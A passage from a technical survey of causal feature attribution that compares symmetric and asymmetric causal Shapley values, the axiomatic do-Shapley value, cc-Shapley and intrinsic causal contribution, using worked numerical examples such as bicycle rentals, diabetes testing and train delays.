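The supplement to the paper shows how the shares change as the link between the features weakens. When both features are 0 and the function returns 0, the symmetric causal shares are −¼ for X1 and −¼ + ε/2 for X2, where ε measures the dependence between the features. These shares approach equality as ε goes to zero. The asymmetric shares are 0 and −½ + ε/2, and they stay far apart however small ε is. Heskes and colleagues found the same gap when they trained neural networks on simulated data, with 100 runs for each strength of the link.

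The objection applies only when features interact. In the running example, if we remove the effect of X1 on X2, each feature adds a fixed amount, so the shares are 1 and 6 in any order. Under XOR, the features matter only in combination, and a fixed order gives the whole joint effect to whichever comes last. Knowing that X1 came earlier gives no reason to deny it a share of a joint effect, although a defender of asymmetric values could reply that the order is information about the world. In practice, we also often can't tell a weak link from no link. This is a serious weakness of asymmetric values for models with strong interactions.

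Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, make a similar complaint, which they express as a violated property. A cause is always added before its effect, so it never gains credit from cooperating with it. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which also proposes adding causal context to Shapley values, points to a different inconsistency, that asymmetric values treat mediation differently depending on whether the features are causes or effects of the target. This can happen because of the order in which features are added. A risk factor that acts through another risk factor is added first and keeps its credit, whereas a symptom that arises from another symptom is added later and may contribute nothing more.

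### When a fixed order is the better choice

Despite the XOR example, Heskes and colleagues think that asymmetric causal values may be preferable when causality derives from a clear temporal order. They cite one psychological tradition, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, suggesting that people judge causes by considering several possible scenarios, which resembles the symmetric version's averaging over orders. Other work they cite suggests that people who look at a chain of events in time mainly credit or blame the root cause, which fits the asymmetric version better. The symmetric version is much less sensitive to mistakes in the assumed causal model.

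Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Researchers often judge the importance of genetic data by how much adding it to clinical variables improves predictions. The improvement is often small, but this may be because genes affect the outcome through the disease state, which the clinical variables already record. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore place the genes before the disease state, which is a plausible causal order. They show that with just these two features, the asymmetric share of the genes includes the effect that passes through the disease state, as it would in mediation analysis. In a simulation with more variables, imposing the order clearly raised the importance of the genes.

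The order is an assumption here too. The genetic data include gene expression (how active genes are), which can be a cause or an effect of a disease. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have a domain expert check the relationships they assume.

The strongest reason to doubt the symmetric version is that it credits a feature for value that came from another feature. In the running example, X2 is 3 partly because X1 is 1. When X2 comes first, it gets credit for its whole value, including the unit that came from X1. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of X1 and X2. X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and X2 is X1 plus a second noise term with the same distribution. For the case X1 = 1, X2 = 2, they report symmetric causal shares of ¾ for X1 and 1¼ for X2, and argue that X1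 should get more than X2.

Their arithmetic exaggerates the case for X1. They take the prediction to be 0 when nothing is fixed, but once X1 is set, they include the second noise term at its mean of ½, so X1 also gets credit for that ½. If we start from the average prediction of 1, the symmetric shares are ¼ for X1 and ¾ for X2, and the asymmetric shares are ½ each. The objection is still reasonable, because the symmetric share of X2 is three times that of X1 even though both noise terms are ½ above their means in this case and contribute equally to X2, which is the larger number and so the output.

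A defender of symmetric values can answer that X2's share is meant to reflect how X2's value affects the prediction, wherever that value came from. If a person set X2 to 2 directly, the output would be 2 regardless of X1. On this view, inheritance matters only if the question is what X2 contributes of its own. Sun and colleagues want to separate these two questions and propose a measure that assigns credit to the arrows of the graph before adding it up for each feature.

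### The bicycle-rental study

Heskes and colleagues' main real-data example uses daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, for 100 rounds on 80% of the days and tested it on the rest. The model's seven features are the number of days since January 2011, two variables that encode the time of year, temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity.

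They placed the day count first in the causal order, then the two seasonal variables, then the four weather variables. They assumed that any remaining dependence between the seasonal variables came from a hidden common cause, and that the weather variables affect one another. A partial order like this is enough for their method, which groups features that share a place in the order. They also approximated the distribution of the features as normal.

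On the test data, marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal values gave the season much more of the credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter. Heskes and colleagues illustrated the difference with two days in 2012, one in October at 13 degrees Celsius and one in December at 13.27 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day.

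Marginal values hardly distinguished the two days. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Symmetric causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and Heskes and colleagues regard this as the most sensible explanation of the three. This compromise comes partly from averaging over orders. In the linear running example, the symmetric causal shares of 2 and 5 are exactly halfway between the marginal shares of 1 and 6 and the asymmetric shares of 3 and 4. For a model based on decision trees, the averaging works the same way, but the result need not fall exactly halfway.

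Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) repeated the example with the same features, causal order and type of model in their paper on *shapr*, a software package that computes all these versions. They also found that asymmetric values give more credit to the season and marginal values give more to temperature. The conditional and causal forms of the asymmetric values hardly differed. But they left symmetric causal values out of the comparison, so their results confirm the two extremes but don't test the compromise that Heskes and colleagues recommend.

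The choice of measure matters less when the features are nearly independent. Heskes and colleagues also trained a small neural network to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. The dependencies between the features were relatively weak, and marginal and symmetric causal values were quite similar. Asymmetric values still put more emphasis on APOE4, a genetic risk factor that affects the protein amyloid beta and that they placed before it in the causal order.

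None of these examples has a correct answer to compare the shares with, so they show only that the measures behave as their definitions imply. The claim that one explanation is more natural than another rests on the appeal to psychology. Heskes and colleagues did not test that claim on people, and they call for user studies to find out whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs.

The later paper *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes an experiment in which non-experts worked with SHAP and with an interactive display of a model's causal graph. The experiment tested whether the graph improved their understanding of the model and helped them reach a desired outcome more efficiently. It didn't test whether people prefer shares computed from a causal graph. A direct test of that preference would show people the same prediction with marginal, symmetric causal and asymmetric shares. Even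 a clear preference would only show which explanation people find natural, not how to divide the part of an effect that two features produce together.

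## Axioms for causal contribution and the do-Shapley value

Jung and colleagues try to determine how to divide a joint effect without relying on what people find natural. They state four axioms for a measure of causal contribution and prove that only one measure satisfies them all. This measure has the same formula as the symmetric causal Shapley value, but they apply it to real-world outcomes as well as predictions.

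### From a prediction to an outcome in the world

We can enter any combination of feature values into a predictive model and read off the result. Jung and colleagues call such a model accessible. Nature is not accessible in this sense. The video-streaming company has records of what its customers did, but it cannot rerun a customer's year with fewer sales calls. The quantity to divide is therefore an expectation:

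E[Y | do(v)]

Y is the outcome, such as renewal, and v lists the values of all the features. E[Y | do(v)] is the average outcome if someone set every feature to its value in v, and it is 7 in the running example. Y is measured from its overall average, so E[Y] = 0. If Y is the output of a program f, then E[Y | do(v)] is f(v), so explaining a prediction is a special case of dividing E[Y | do(v)] among the features. The company's ad spending does not affect renewal, so its share of E[Y | do(v)] is zero, although it can have a nonzero share of the trained model's prediction.

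*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats "do-Shapley value" and "causal Shapley value" as synonyms, but Jung and colleagues describe their do-Shapley value as a generalization to outcomes that an analyst cannot query at will. The analyst then has to infer the effects of interventions from existing records, which is possible only for some causal graphs.

### The four axioms

Let φᵢ be the share of feature i, and let w stand for the values of any set of other features, including the empty set. The axioms are:

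- Perfect assignment: the shares add up to the whole target, so Σ φᵢ = E[Y | do(v)].
- Causal irrelevance: if setting feature i never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else is set, its share is zero. In symbols, if P(y | do(vᵢ, w)) = P(y | do(w)) for all y and w, then φᵢ = 0.
- Causal symmetry: if setting feature i always has the same result as setting feature j, they get equal shares. In symbols, if P(y | do(vᵢ, w)) = P(y | do(vⱼ, w)) for all y and all w that contain neither feature, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
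- Causal approximation: for any set S of features, the shares of its members should add up to roughly the effect of setting them all. Formally, the shares minimize Σ ω(S) · (E[Y | do(v_S)] − Σ φᵢ)², where the outer sum runs over all sets S, the inner sum runs over the members of S, and the weights ω(S) are positive and bounded but otherwise unspecified.

The theorem states that exactly one measure satisfies all four: the Shapley value with v(S) = E[Y | do(v_S)].

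In the running example, v({X1}) = 3, v({X2}) = 6 and v({X1, X2}) = 7. If a is the share of X1 and b the share of X2, causal approximation asks for a near 3, b near 6 and a + b near 7. We cannot have all three exactly, because 3 + 6 = 9. Perfect assignment makes a + b exactly 7. With equal weights on the other two, we minimize

(3 − a)² + (6 − b)² subject to a + b = 7

The excess of 2 comes off in equal parts, which gives a = 2 and b = 5, the causal Shapley values from before.

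As printed, the approximation axiom does not quite fit with perfect assignment. If all three sets have a weight of 1 and we impose no constraint, the minimum is at a = 7/3 and b = 16/3, which add up to 7⅔ rather than the required total. Some gap remains for any finite weight on the full set. Imposing the total as a constraint, as above, fixes this and leaves the do-Shapley value unchanged.

The unspecified weights are a bigger problem. If the error for X1 counts three times as much as the error for X2, the solution becomes (2.5, 4.5). Varying the weights can give any division strictly between (3, 4), the shares when X1 comes first, and (1, 6), the shares when X2 comes first. So these two axioms alone leave open almost everything on which symmetric and asymmetric values disagree. Causal symmetry does not directly settle the division either, because setting X1 and setting X2 have different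 effects here. It helps only if the same weights must be used for every model, which the proof requires but the axiom does not state.

### How the proof fixes the weights

With two features, the argument in the appendix to the paper is short enough to give in full.

1. Causal approximation makes the shares linear. The solution of a weighted least-squares problem is a linear function of the numbers being fitted, so φ₁ = p·v({X1}) + q·v({X2}) + r·v({X1, X2}). The constants p, q and r depend on the weights but not on the model.
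2. Causal irrelevance turns this into a sum of additions. Jung and colleagues use artificial test models in which the expected outcome is 1 if every feature in a chosen set T has been set to 1, and 0 otherwise. With T = {X2}, X1 is irrelevant and must get zero, while v({X2}) and v({X1, X2}) are both 1. Hence q + r = 0, and φ₁ = p·v({X1}) + r·[v({X1, X2}) − v({X2})].
3. Causal symmetry makes the constants equal across features. With T = {X1, X2}, neither feature achieves anything alone, so the share of X1 is r and the share of X2 is the corresponding constant in its own formula. The two must be equal.
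4. Perfect assignment sets their size. In that same test model the shares add up to 1, so r = ½. With T = {X1}, X1 must get the whole 1, so p + r = 1 and p = ½.

For our case this gives φ₁ = ½·3 + ½·(7 − 6) = 2. With more features, the proof works from the largest sets down to the smallest. Symmetry then makes the weight on adding a feature depend only on how many features are already set, and perfect assignment gives the Shapley weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!.

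After step 2, asymmetric Shapley values are still possible. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that all measures built from weighted additions in this way satisfy linearity and the null player property, but in general neither efficiency nor symmetry. Step 3 rules out fixed causal orders.

With two features, an irrelevant one gets zero whatever the weights ω(S) are, but with three, irrelevance restricts the weights. Suppose we add an X3 that affects nothing and keep the total at 7. If single features and pairs have equal weight, the shares are 2, 5 and 0. If single features weigh three times as much as pairs, the shares are about 2.17, 5.17 and −0.33, so X3 gets a negative share despite having no effect. Symmetry makes the weights equal for sets of the same size, and irrelevance then fixes the ratio between sizes.

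The test models are causal versions of unanimity games, in which a group achieves something only if all its members take part. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) uses these games to prove that the ordinary Shapley value is unique, since every value function is a weighted sum of them. Our value function is 3 times the game for X1 plus 6 times the game for X2 minus 2 times the game for both. Splitting the −2 evenly again gives 3 − 1 = 2 for X1 and 6 − 1 = 5 for X2.

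### What the axioms assume

Jung and colleagues stress that their axioms do not fix a value function in advance, whereas the classical uniqueness theorem takes v as given. This is formally true, but their approximation axiom already contains E[Y | do(v_S)]. If we replaced interventions with observations throughout the axioms, essentially the same proof would single out the conditional Shapley value. The axioms therefore give no independent reason to base the shares on interventions. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) directly chooses the interventional value function and then cites the classical axioms, with linearity in place of approximation.

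Causal irrelevance is the hardest axiom to deny, because it is difficult to see what a causal share could mean for a feature if no intervention on it can change the outcome. Conditional Shapley values violate this axiom. In the paper's example, a hidden common cause makes V1 and V2 always equal, each is 0 or 1 with probability ½, and only V2 affects Y. If Y = V2 and both features are 1, observing V1 = 1 raises the expected outcome from ½ to 1, so V1 and V2 each get a conditional share of ¼. Setting V1 by intervention does not change Y, so the do-Shapley values are 0 for V1 and ½ for V2.

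A feature can have a do-Shapley value of zero and still be causally relevant, so the converse of the axiom does not hold. For example, a discount that made renewals more variable without changing their average would be relevant, since it changes the distribution of Y, but its do-Shapley value would be zero. A company that cares about such effects would have to divide a quantity other than the mean among the features, which the method allows.

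Jung and colleagues simulated outcomes from Y = 3·V1 + 0.4·V2 + V3 plus noise, under three causal graphs. They compared the importance ranking from conditional values with the true do-Shapley ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52, so the choice between the two measures can nearly reverse a ranking, even with three features and a linear outcome. The experiment cannot show that the do-Shapley ranking is better, because it used that ranking as the standard.

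Perfect assignment requires us to accept E[Y | do(v)] as the total. For the loyal customer Alice, that is the average outcome if everyone had her feature values, rather than what happened to her. In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) argue that do-Shapley values therefore cannot explain a single observed change, such as one bad day in an advertising system. They adapt the four axioms to counterfactuals, keeping the noise terms at that day's values and replacing features with their values on a reference day.

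In Sharma and colleagues' example, a system crashes when its load, 0.5·X1 + 0.4·X2 + 0.9·X3, reaches 0.9. All three inputs go from 0 to 1, and the system crashes. X3 alone would have been enough, as would X1 and X2 together. The formula gives X3 a share of ⅔ and the others ⅙ each. When the outcome has noise of its own, the shares need not add up to the observed change, because they cover only the change due to the inputs, with the noise fixed at its value that day. The method leaves the rest unassigned.

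Causal approximation guarantees only that the shares are the best additive fit, which can still be poor. In the XOR example, setting either feature alone has no effect on the expected prediction, yet each gets a share of ¼. Even in the linear running example, the shares are 2 and 5, while the separate effects are 3 and 6. Adopting the axiom means assuming that one number per feature is useful even when the features act jointly.

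### Symmetry and intrinsic causal contribution

Causal symmetry is the most contestable axiom. In the earlier case of two features that carry the same information, suppose that X2 is an exact copy of X1 and is the only feature on which the outcome depends. Setting either feature to a given value has the same result, so under the axiom they receive equal shares. Marginal values would give everything to X2 and asymmetric values would give everything to X1, so anyone who prefers either answer has a reason to reject the axiom.

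Intrinsic causal contribution (ICC), which credits a variable only for what its own noise term adds, violates it too. Jung and colleagues give a counterexample that can be restated with the streaming company. V1 is whether the company called a customer, which it does half the time. V2 is whether the customer knows about an offer. Customers always know about it after a call, and with probability ½ they learn of it by other means. Customers who know about the offer renew with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2, so the overall renewal rate is 0.65.

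For a customer who got a call and knows about the offer, setting V1 to 1, V2 to 1, or both raises the renewal probability by 0.15, to 0.8. This rise splits evenly between the two features, so each has a do-Shapley value of 0.075.

The version of ICC for a single case fixes the noise terms instead. Jung and colleagues assume that this customer would not have heard of the offer without the call. Fixing the noise of V1 gives 0.8, fixing the noise of V2 gives 0.5, since only a call can now inform the customer, and fixing both gives 0.8. The shares are:

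V1: ½(0.8 − 0.65) + ½(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.225  
V2: ½(0.5 − 0.65) + ½(0.8 − 0.8) = −0.075

The paper prints 0.075 for V2, which must be a misprint because the shares have to add up to 0.15. Two of its noise probabilities are also misprinted.

The example has another weakness, because the records would look the same if the customer could also have heard of the offer by other means. Under that assumption, both ICC shares are 0.075 and the asymmetry disappears. Jung and colleagues describe ICC as meant for models where the noise values can be determined from the observations, which is not the case here. Their conclusion still holds, because the case where X2 is an exact copy of X1 is a cleaner counterexample. X2 has no noise of its own in that case, so ICC assigns the whole contribution to X1.

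Violating causal symmetry counts against ICC only as a measure of what would happen if someone set the features, which is what the company needs when it compares policies. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024) set out to separate the information a variable adds from the information it gets from its ancestors. A perfect copy adds none, so a measure that gave it half the credit would fail at that task. ICC also satisfies a different symmetry. It is a Shapley value with noise terms as players, so two noise terms that always add the same amount get the same share.

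### Attributing an outcome to some of the features

A company may want shares only for the features it controls. Jung and colleagues allow this by removing the other features from the graph and computing do-Shapley values for those that remain. The smaller graph has to keep the causal connections that ran through the removed features:

- If one remaining variable affects another only through removed ones, a direct arrow replaces that route.
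- If a removed variable was a common cause of two remaining ones, a two-headed arrow joins them to mark a hidden common cause.

The total changes as well, because nobody sets the removed features any more:

| Features that get shares | Total | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| X1 only | 3 | 3 | – |
| X2 only | 6 | – | 6 |

If X2 is removed, the share of X1 rises from 2 to 3, because the effect of X1 now includes how X2 responds to it. If X1 is removed instead, X2 gets 6, which is the effect of setting X2 while X1 varies as usual, and a two-headed arrow joins X2 and f in the graph. The column for X1 can stay in the data even though X1 no longer gets a share, and the company may need it to estimate the effect of X2.

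Jung and colleagues suggest including only the direct causes of Y when features that act only indirectly should get nothing. For f = 2·X2, X2 is the only direct cause, so it gets all 6. However, this restriction does not remove the indirect effects of a feature that also acts directly. For f = X1 + 2·X2, both features are direct causes and both stay in the list, so half of the share of X1 still comes from its effect on X2.

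### Collider bias and cc-Shapley values

The features so far have been causes of the outcome, but in medical diagnosis the disease often causes the measurements. Setting a patient's glucose reading does not affect whether the patient has diabetes, so do-Shapley values for such measurements are all zero. These values are correct, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which readings indicate the disease. Conditional values do reflect such evidence, but they can be misleading in a different way.

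In *cc-Shapley*, Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. Glucose G depends on carbohydrate intake C, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) and on noise U:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

Diabetes has a probability of 0.15 and is independent of breakfast. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and U has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. G is a collider, a variable that two others both affect, so observing it makes its causes informative about each other. Given only a reading of 150, the probability of diabetes is about 0.92. If we then learn that the patient ate 110 units of carbohydrate, the probability drops to about 0.21, because the breakfast explains much of the reading. The conditional share of carbohydrates is negative, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

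One remedy is to look at each feature alone, since carbohydrates by themselves say nothing about diabetes. But that misses features that are informative only in combination, as in XOR. Martin and Haufe instead observe the feature they are assessing and intervene on the others, which they call its context:

I(Xⱼ, S) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context) averages this over all sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting G, unlike observing it, does not make C informative about Y, so carbohydrates get zero. For a patient with G = 150 and C = 110, the measures give:

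| | Glucose | Carbohydrates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.06 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The probability of diabetes given both measurements is only 0.06 above the base rate, so the cc-Shapley values do not add up to this difference. Martin and Haufe accept the loss of efficiency and equal treatment. Any association between the assessed feature and the target counts, but the context counts only through its causal effects, so no single value function v(S) covers both roles.

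Causal Shapley values for a trained model still give carbohydrates a negative share. Martin and Haufe call this false, but it correctly describes the model. A good model should lower its prediction when breakfast explains the glucose reading, and someone checking the model would want to see that it does. The share should not be interpreted as a fact about what leads to diabetes.

The second diabetes example is a simulation in which a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise blood glucose and average blood sugar. Body mass index had a negative conditional value because the two blood measurements are colliders, but its cc-Shapley value was positive. Neither blood measurement affects body mass index or diabetes, so every term in the average is the same, and the cc-Shapley value of body mass index equals its importance when considered alone.

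Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features. In each, they estimated how strongly X1 alone predicts the target, and how strongly it does so when X2 is observed or set by intervention. Where X2 was mainly a collider, observing it usually moved the estimate far from its value for X1 alone, whereas setting it left the estimate unchanged. They inferred the causal graphs with an algorithm that requires noise that is not normally distributed. Most applications cannot guarantee this condition, so an expert needs to provide the graph.

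Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, and predicted the level of one of them, PKA. Another protein, PKC, has a slight positive association with PKA on its own. PKC's conditional values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the correct importance of each protein is unknown. Martin and Haufe judge the results by how closely they match the pattern for single proteins, although they argue elsewhere that measuring importance one feature at a time is insufficient.

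Removing collider bias leaves some non-causal associations in place. If hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings, sales alone predict drownings, and this association still counts toward their cc-Shapley value. Ice-cream sales therefore get a share of the credit even though banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings, which violates causal irrelevance. Martin and Haufe need to allow such associations because a glucose reading, which helps detect diabetes but does not cause it, would otherwise get no credit.

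## Crediting a variable only for what it adds: intrinsic causal contribution

Under causal symmetry, a variable that merely copies its cause gets half the credit. Janzing and colleagues think it should get none, and they designed intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) on that basis. Their paper first appeared in 2020 and was published in 2024.

In one of their examples, train C waits for passengers from train B, and train B waits for passengers from train A. Train A is often very late, while B and C add little delay of their own. Keeping B on schedule would remove most of C's delays, so B has a large causal effect on C. But nearly all the delay B passes on comes from A, and ICC credits B only with the delay B adds.

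In another example, three authors write a document in turn, each adding to the file that the previous one sent. Replacing the second author's file with a different one would also remove the first author's text, but we would not conclude that the second author wrote that text. *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a user guide for the causal inference software DoWhy, compares a variable that only passes on what it receives to a guest at a charity event who passes the donation box along without putting anything in.

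### From noise terms to shares

What a variable adds is its noise term. The construction has four steps:

1. Substitute the equations into one another until the target depends on noise terms alone. In the running example this gives f = 3·N1 + 2·N2.
2. Choose a measure of uncertainty ψ, and work out how much uncertainty about the target remains once we know the noise terms in some set I.
3. Find how much further the uncertainty falls when we also learn Nⱼ. This is the plain ICC of variable j, given I.
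4. Average the result over all orders of learning the noise terms, with the Shapley weights.

For a target Y, the third step is

ICC(Xⱼ → Y | I) = ψ(Y | N_I) − ψ(Y | N_I, Nⱼ)

With variance as the measure, ψ is the average variance of Y that remains after we learn some of the noise terms. In the running example, f has a variance of 3²·1 + 2²·1 = 13. Learning N1 leaves 4, learning N2 leaves 9, and learning both leaves nothing. N1 therefore removes 9 and N2 removes 4, whichever we learn first, so X1 gets about 69% of the variance and X2 about 31%. Janzing and colleagues show that in linear models the averaged measure reduces to a simple analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for splitting a variance among independent sources.

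ICC removes credit only for what a variable inherits from upstream variables. X1 inherits nothing, so it gets credit for all the downstream effects of its noise. These include the two thirds of its coefficient of 3 that come through X2, so ICC is not a measure of direct effects.

DoWhy applies the variance version to 1,000 simulated days of train delays. Each delay is the previous train's delay plus a positive random amount, and the random amounts for train A are five times as spread out as those for B and C. The variance of C's delay splits into 8.74 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.35 for C itself, so A contributes about 92% of the variance. C, the target, has its own share because it has a noise term, unlike f in the running example.

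The entropy version measures uncertainty in bits, using the formula H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log₂ p(y). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a known outcome has an entropy of zero. The ICC of a variable is the number of bits by which learning its noise term lowers the entropy of the target.

This version suits the document. If the three authors write their sections independently, the entropy of the final text is the sum of the entropies of the sections, and each author contributes the entropy of their own section. If the second author instead translates the first section by a fixed rule, the second author contributes zero bits, however long the translation is. Bits measure how much a contribution varies, not its merit, so an author who types random letters would contribute more than one who writes predictable prose.

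Entropy works less well for continuous targets. In the running example, with normal noise, learning N1 first lowers the entropy of f by ½·log₂(13/4), or about 0.85 bits. Learning N2 afterwards determines f exactly, so the entropy falls without limit. The total reduction is then infinite and can't be divided among the variables, so variance is more convenient for such a model.

The mean does not work because, according to DoWhy, averaging the expected target over everything we might learn about the noise gives the original expected target. Learning about the noise therefore doesn't lower the expected target on average, so every share is zero. To attribute the average delay of train C, we would have to compare it with a schedule on which B adds no delay, which requires choosing a reference value for B's noise.

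### Structure-preserving interventions

So far the construction is about information, and one variable can give information about another without affecting it. Noise terms are a special case because they have no causes within the model and are independent of one another, so learning that N2 = 2 gives the same distribution of f as setting N2 to 2. But nobody can set N2, and often we cannot observe it either.

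Janzing and colleagues therefore describe an intervention on the observed variable that has the same result. For X2 it works as follows:

1. Read off the value that X1 actually has.
2. Draw a new noise value from the usual distribution of N2.
3. Set X2 to the sum of the two.

Here, unlike under do(X2 = 3), X2 still depends on X1 in the same way, and the joint distribution of X1, X2 and f does not change. This is why the intervention is called "structure-preserving".

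In the train example, a controller could wait to see how late A is, draw B's additional delay from past records, and release B accordingly. If the controller uses the same draw every day, C's delay will vary less than before, and the reduction in variance is B's contribution. In the running example, using the same draw for X2 every time lowers the variance of f from 13 to 9, so X2 contributes 4.

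The procedure gives ICC a causal meaning, but it is rarely the intervention a decision-maker has in mind. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies ICC to the inputs of trained networks. Its motivating example is a network that predicts recovery time from a patient's initial health, treatment and aftercare. Severely ill patients get more aggressive treatment, so a careless analyst may blame the treatment for their slow recovery. The paper suggests that doctors could use ICC to look for treatments with an intrinsic benefit.

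In a medical example, the intrinsic causal contribution (ICC) of treatment measures how much of the variation in recovery time comes from differences in treatment that initial health does not account for. This makes it a poor guide to whether doctors should prescribe the treatment. If doctors choose the treatment by a fixed rule from the patient's initial health, treatment has no noise term, and its ICC is zero even if it halves the recovery time. Variance also has no sign, so a treatment that lengthens recovery by a week can get the same contribution as one that shortens it by a week. To decide whether to prescribe a treatment, doctors need the effect of an ordinary intervention on it.

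### Copies and missing variables

The copy test shows most clearly how ICC differs from measures based on ordinary interventions. Put an exact copy K of X1 into the running example, and let everything that depended on X1 depend on K instead:

X1 = N1  
K = X1  
X2 = K + N2  
f = K + 2·X2

Substituting the equations still gives f = 3·N1 + 2·N2. K has no noise, so its contribution is zero, and the contributions of the other two variables are still 9 and 4.

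For a fair comparison, we can divide the same variance with a Shapley measure based on do-interventions. Its value function is the amount by which the variance of f falls when we set some of the features, averaged over the values they usually take. Without the copy, setting X1 leaves a variance of 4, setting X2 leaves 1 and setting both leaves 0. The shares are ½(13 − 4) + ½(1 − 0) = 5 for X1 and ½(13 − 1) + ½(4 − 0) = 8 for X2. Adding the copy changes them:

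| | X1 | K | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do-based, without the copy | 5 | – | 8 |
| do-based, with the copy | 3.17 | 3.17 | 6.67 |
| ICC, without the copy | 9 | – | 4 |
| ICC, with the copy | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Even before the copy is added, the two measures rank the features in opposite orders. The do-based measure credits X2 for variation that began in X1, because setting X2 stops that variation from passing through it. When the copy is added, X2's credit falls by 1.33, although neither its equation nor its effect on f has changed in substance. This could happen if someone recorded the same sales calls in two database columns, one of which feeds the other.

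Jung and colleagues would accept the credit for K, because holding K fixed would remove most of the variation in f, and an engineer deciding where to intervene would want to know that. The argument for ICC is that adding variables that only pass a signal along should not change how much credit goes to the variables the signal came from. Someone who wants to see that the signal passed through K could use a method that assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph, such as Shapley Flow.

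Leaving out a real variable, however, can change the results, because its noise is then attributed to variables that remain in the model. If the railway company has no data on train A, the delay that A caused looks like B's own. In the simulated timetable, B's contribution would rise from 0.45 to about 9.2, or 96% of the total. B's intrinsic contribution therefore depends on which variables the model includes.

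If we omit a variable that lies between a cause and the target, its noise becomes part of the target's noise. Dropping X2 from the running example leaves f = 3·X1 + 2·N2, where N2 is now part of the noise of f. X1 keeps its contribution of 9, and the contribution of 4 moves from X2 to f. With interactions, the remaining shares can change too. Suppose X is a fair coin that passes its result to Y as a bit, and Y passes a bit to Z. Y and Z each flip the bit they receive if their own fair coin lands heads. Z then depends on three coins, and any two of them give no information about Z without the third, so each variable gets a third of a bit. If we leave out Y, its coin merges with Z's, only two variables share the credit, and X gets half a bit.

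### The same data, different contributions

The main objection to ICC also comes from XOR. Let X and Y be two fair coins with an arrow from X to Y, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Two sets of equations fit:

- Y = N_Y, where N_Y is a fair coin. Y ignores X.
- Y = X XOR N_Y. Y depends on both.

The two equations have the same graph and produce the same data. They also give the same result in every experiment, because Y remains a fair coin whatever value we give X. Under the first equation, X contributes 0 bits. Under the second, learning X first gives no information about Y, but learning it after N_Y determines Y, which adds 1 bit. X therefore contributes ½ bit, the average over the two orders. So ICC is a counterfactual quantity, on the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy, and neither passive data nor experiments on X and Y determine it.

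The same thing happens in the altered version of the running example, where N2 enters with a minus sign whenever X1 is negative. This version agrees with the original equations on all data and experiments. The variance of f is still 13, and learning N1 first still removes 9. But learning N2 first now removes nothing, because N2 raises f in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. Learning N2 second removes 4, and learning N1 second removes all 13. The averaged contributions of N1 and N2 are therefore 11 and 2 instead of 9 and 4.

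Janzing and colleagues reply with an example from encryption. Combining a message bit with a random secret key by XOR produces a cipher bit that is statistically independent of the message. Yet the message matters, because anyone who has the key can recover it from the cipher, and a different message with the same key would have given a different cipher. A measure that gives the message zero misses this, as does any other measure based only on how interventions change the distribution of Y. On this view, the two sets of equations disagree because they describe mechanisms that really differ.

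The reply shows that the difference can be real, but it is less help to someone who has to choose between the equations. With encryption, we know the mechanism because somebody designed it, and somebody holds the key. If the key were a recorded variable with its own arrow to Y, we could tell the two mechanisms apart from the data. But most noise terms stand for everything the analyst didn't measure, and then the ½ bit depends on a modelling choice that no observation can check. The structure-preserving intervention doesn't settle the choice either, because an experimenter could imitate the usual behaviour of Y with either equation, and the contribution of X would depend on which one they used.

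One solution is a version of ICC, also defined by Saha and colleagues, that uses only cause-first orders instead of averaging over all orders. By a lemma they credit to Janzing and colleagues, knowing the noise terms of the variables so far in such an order leaves as much uncertainty about the target as observing or setting those variables. We can therefore compute the contributions from observational data and the graph, provided there are no hidden common causes. For the XOR pair, X gets 0 and Y's own noise gets 1 bit under both equations. For the running example, the contributions are 9 and 4 under both.

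This version has the same drawback that Heskes and colleagues identified in asymmetric Shapley values. The message comes first, so it gets no credit for the cipher. Janzing and colleagues see the version's avoidance of counterfactuals as a weakness, whereas Saha and colleagues consider it the main advantage and recommend the two versions for different contexts.

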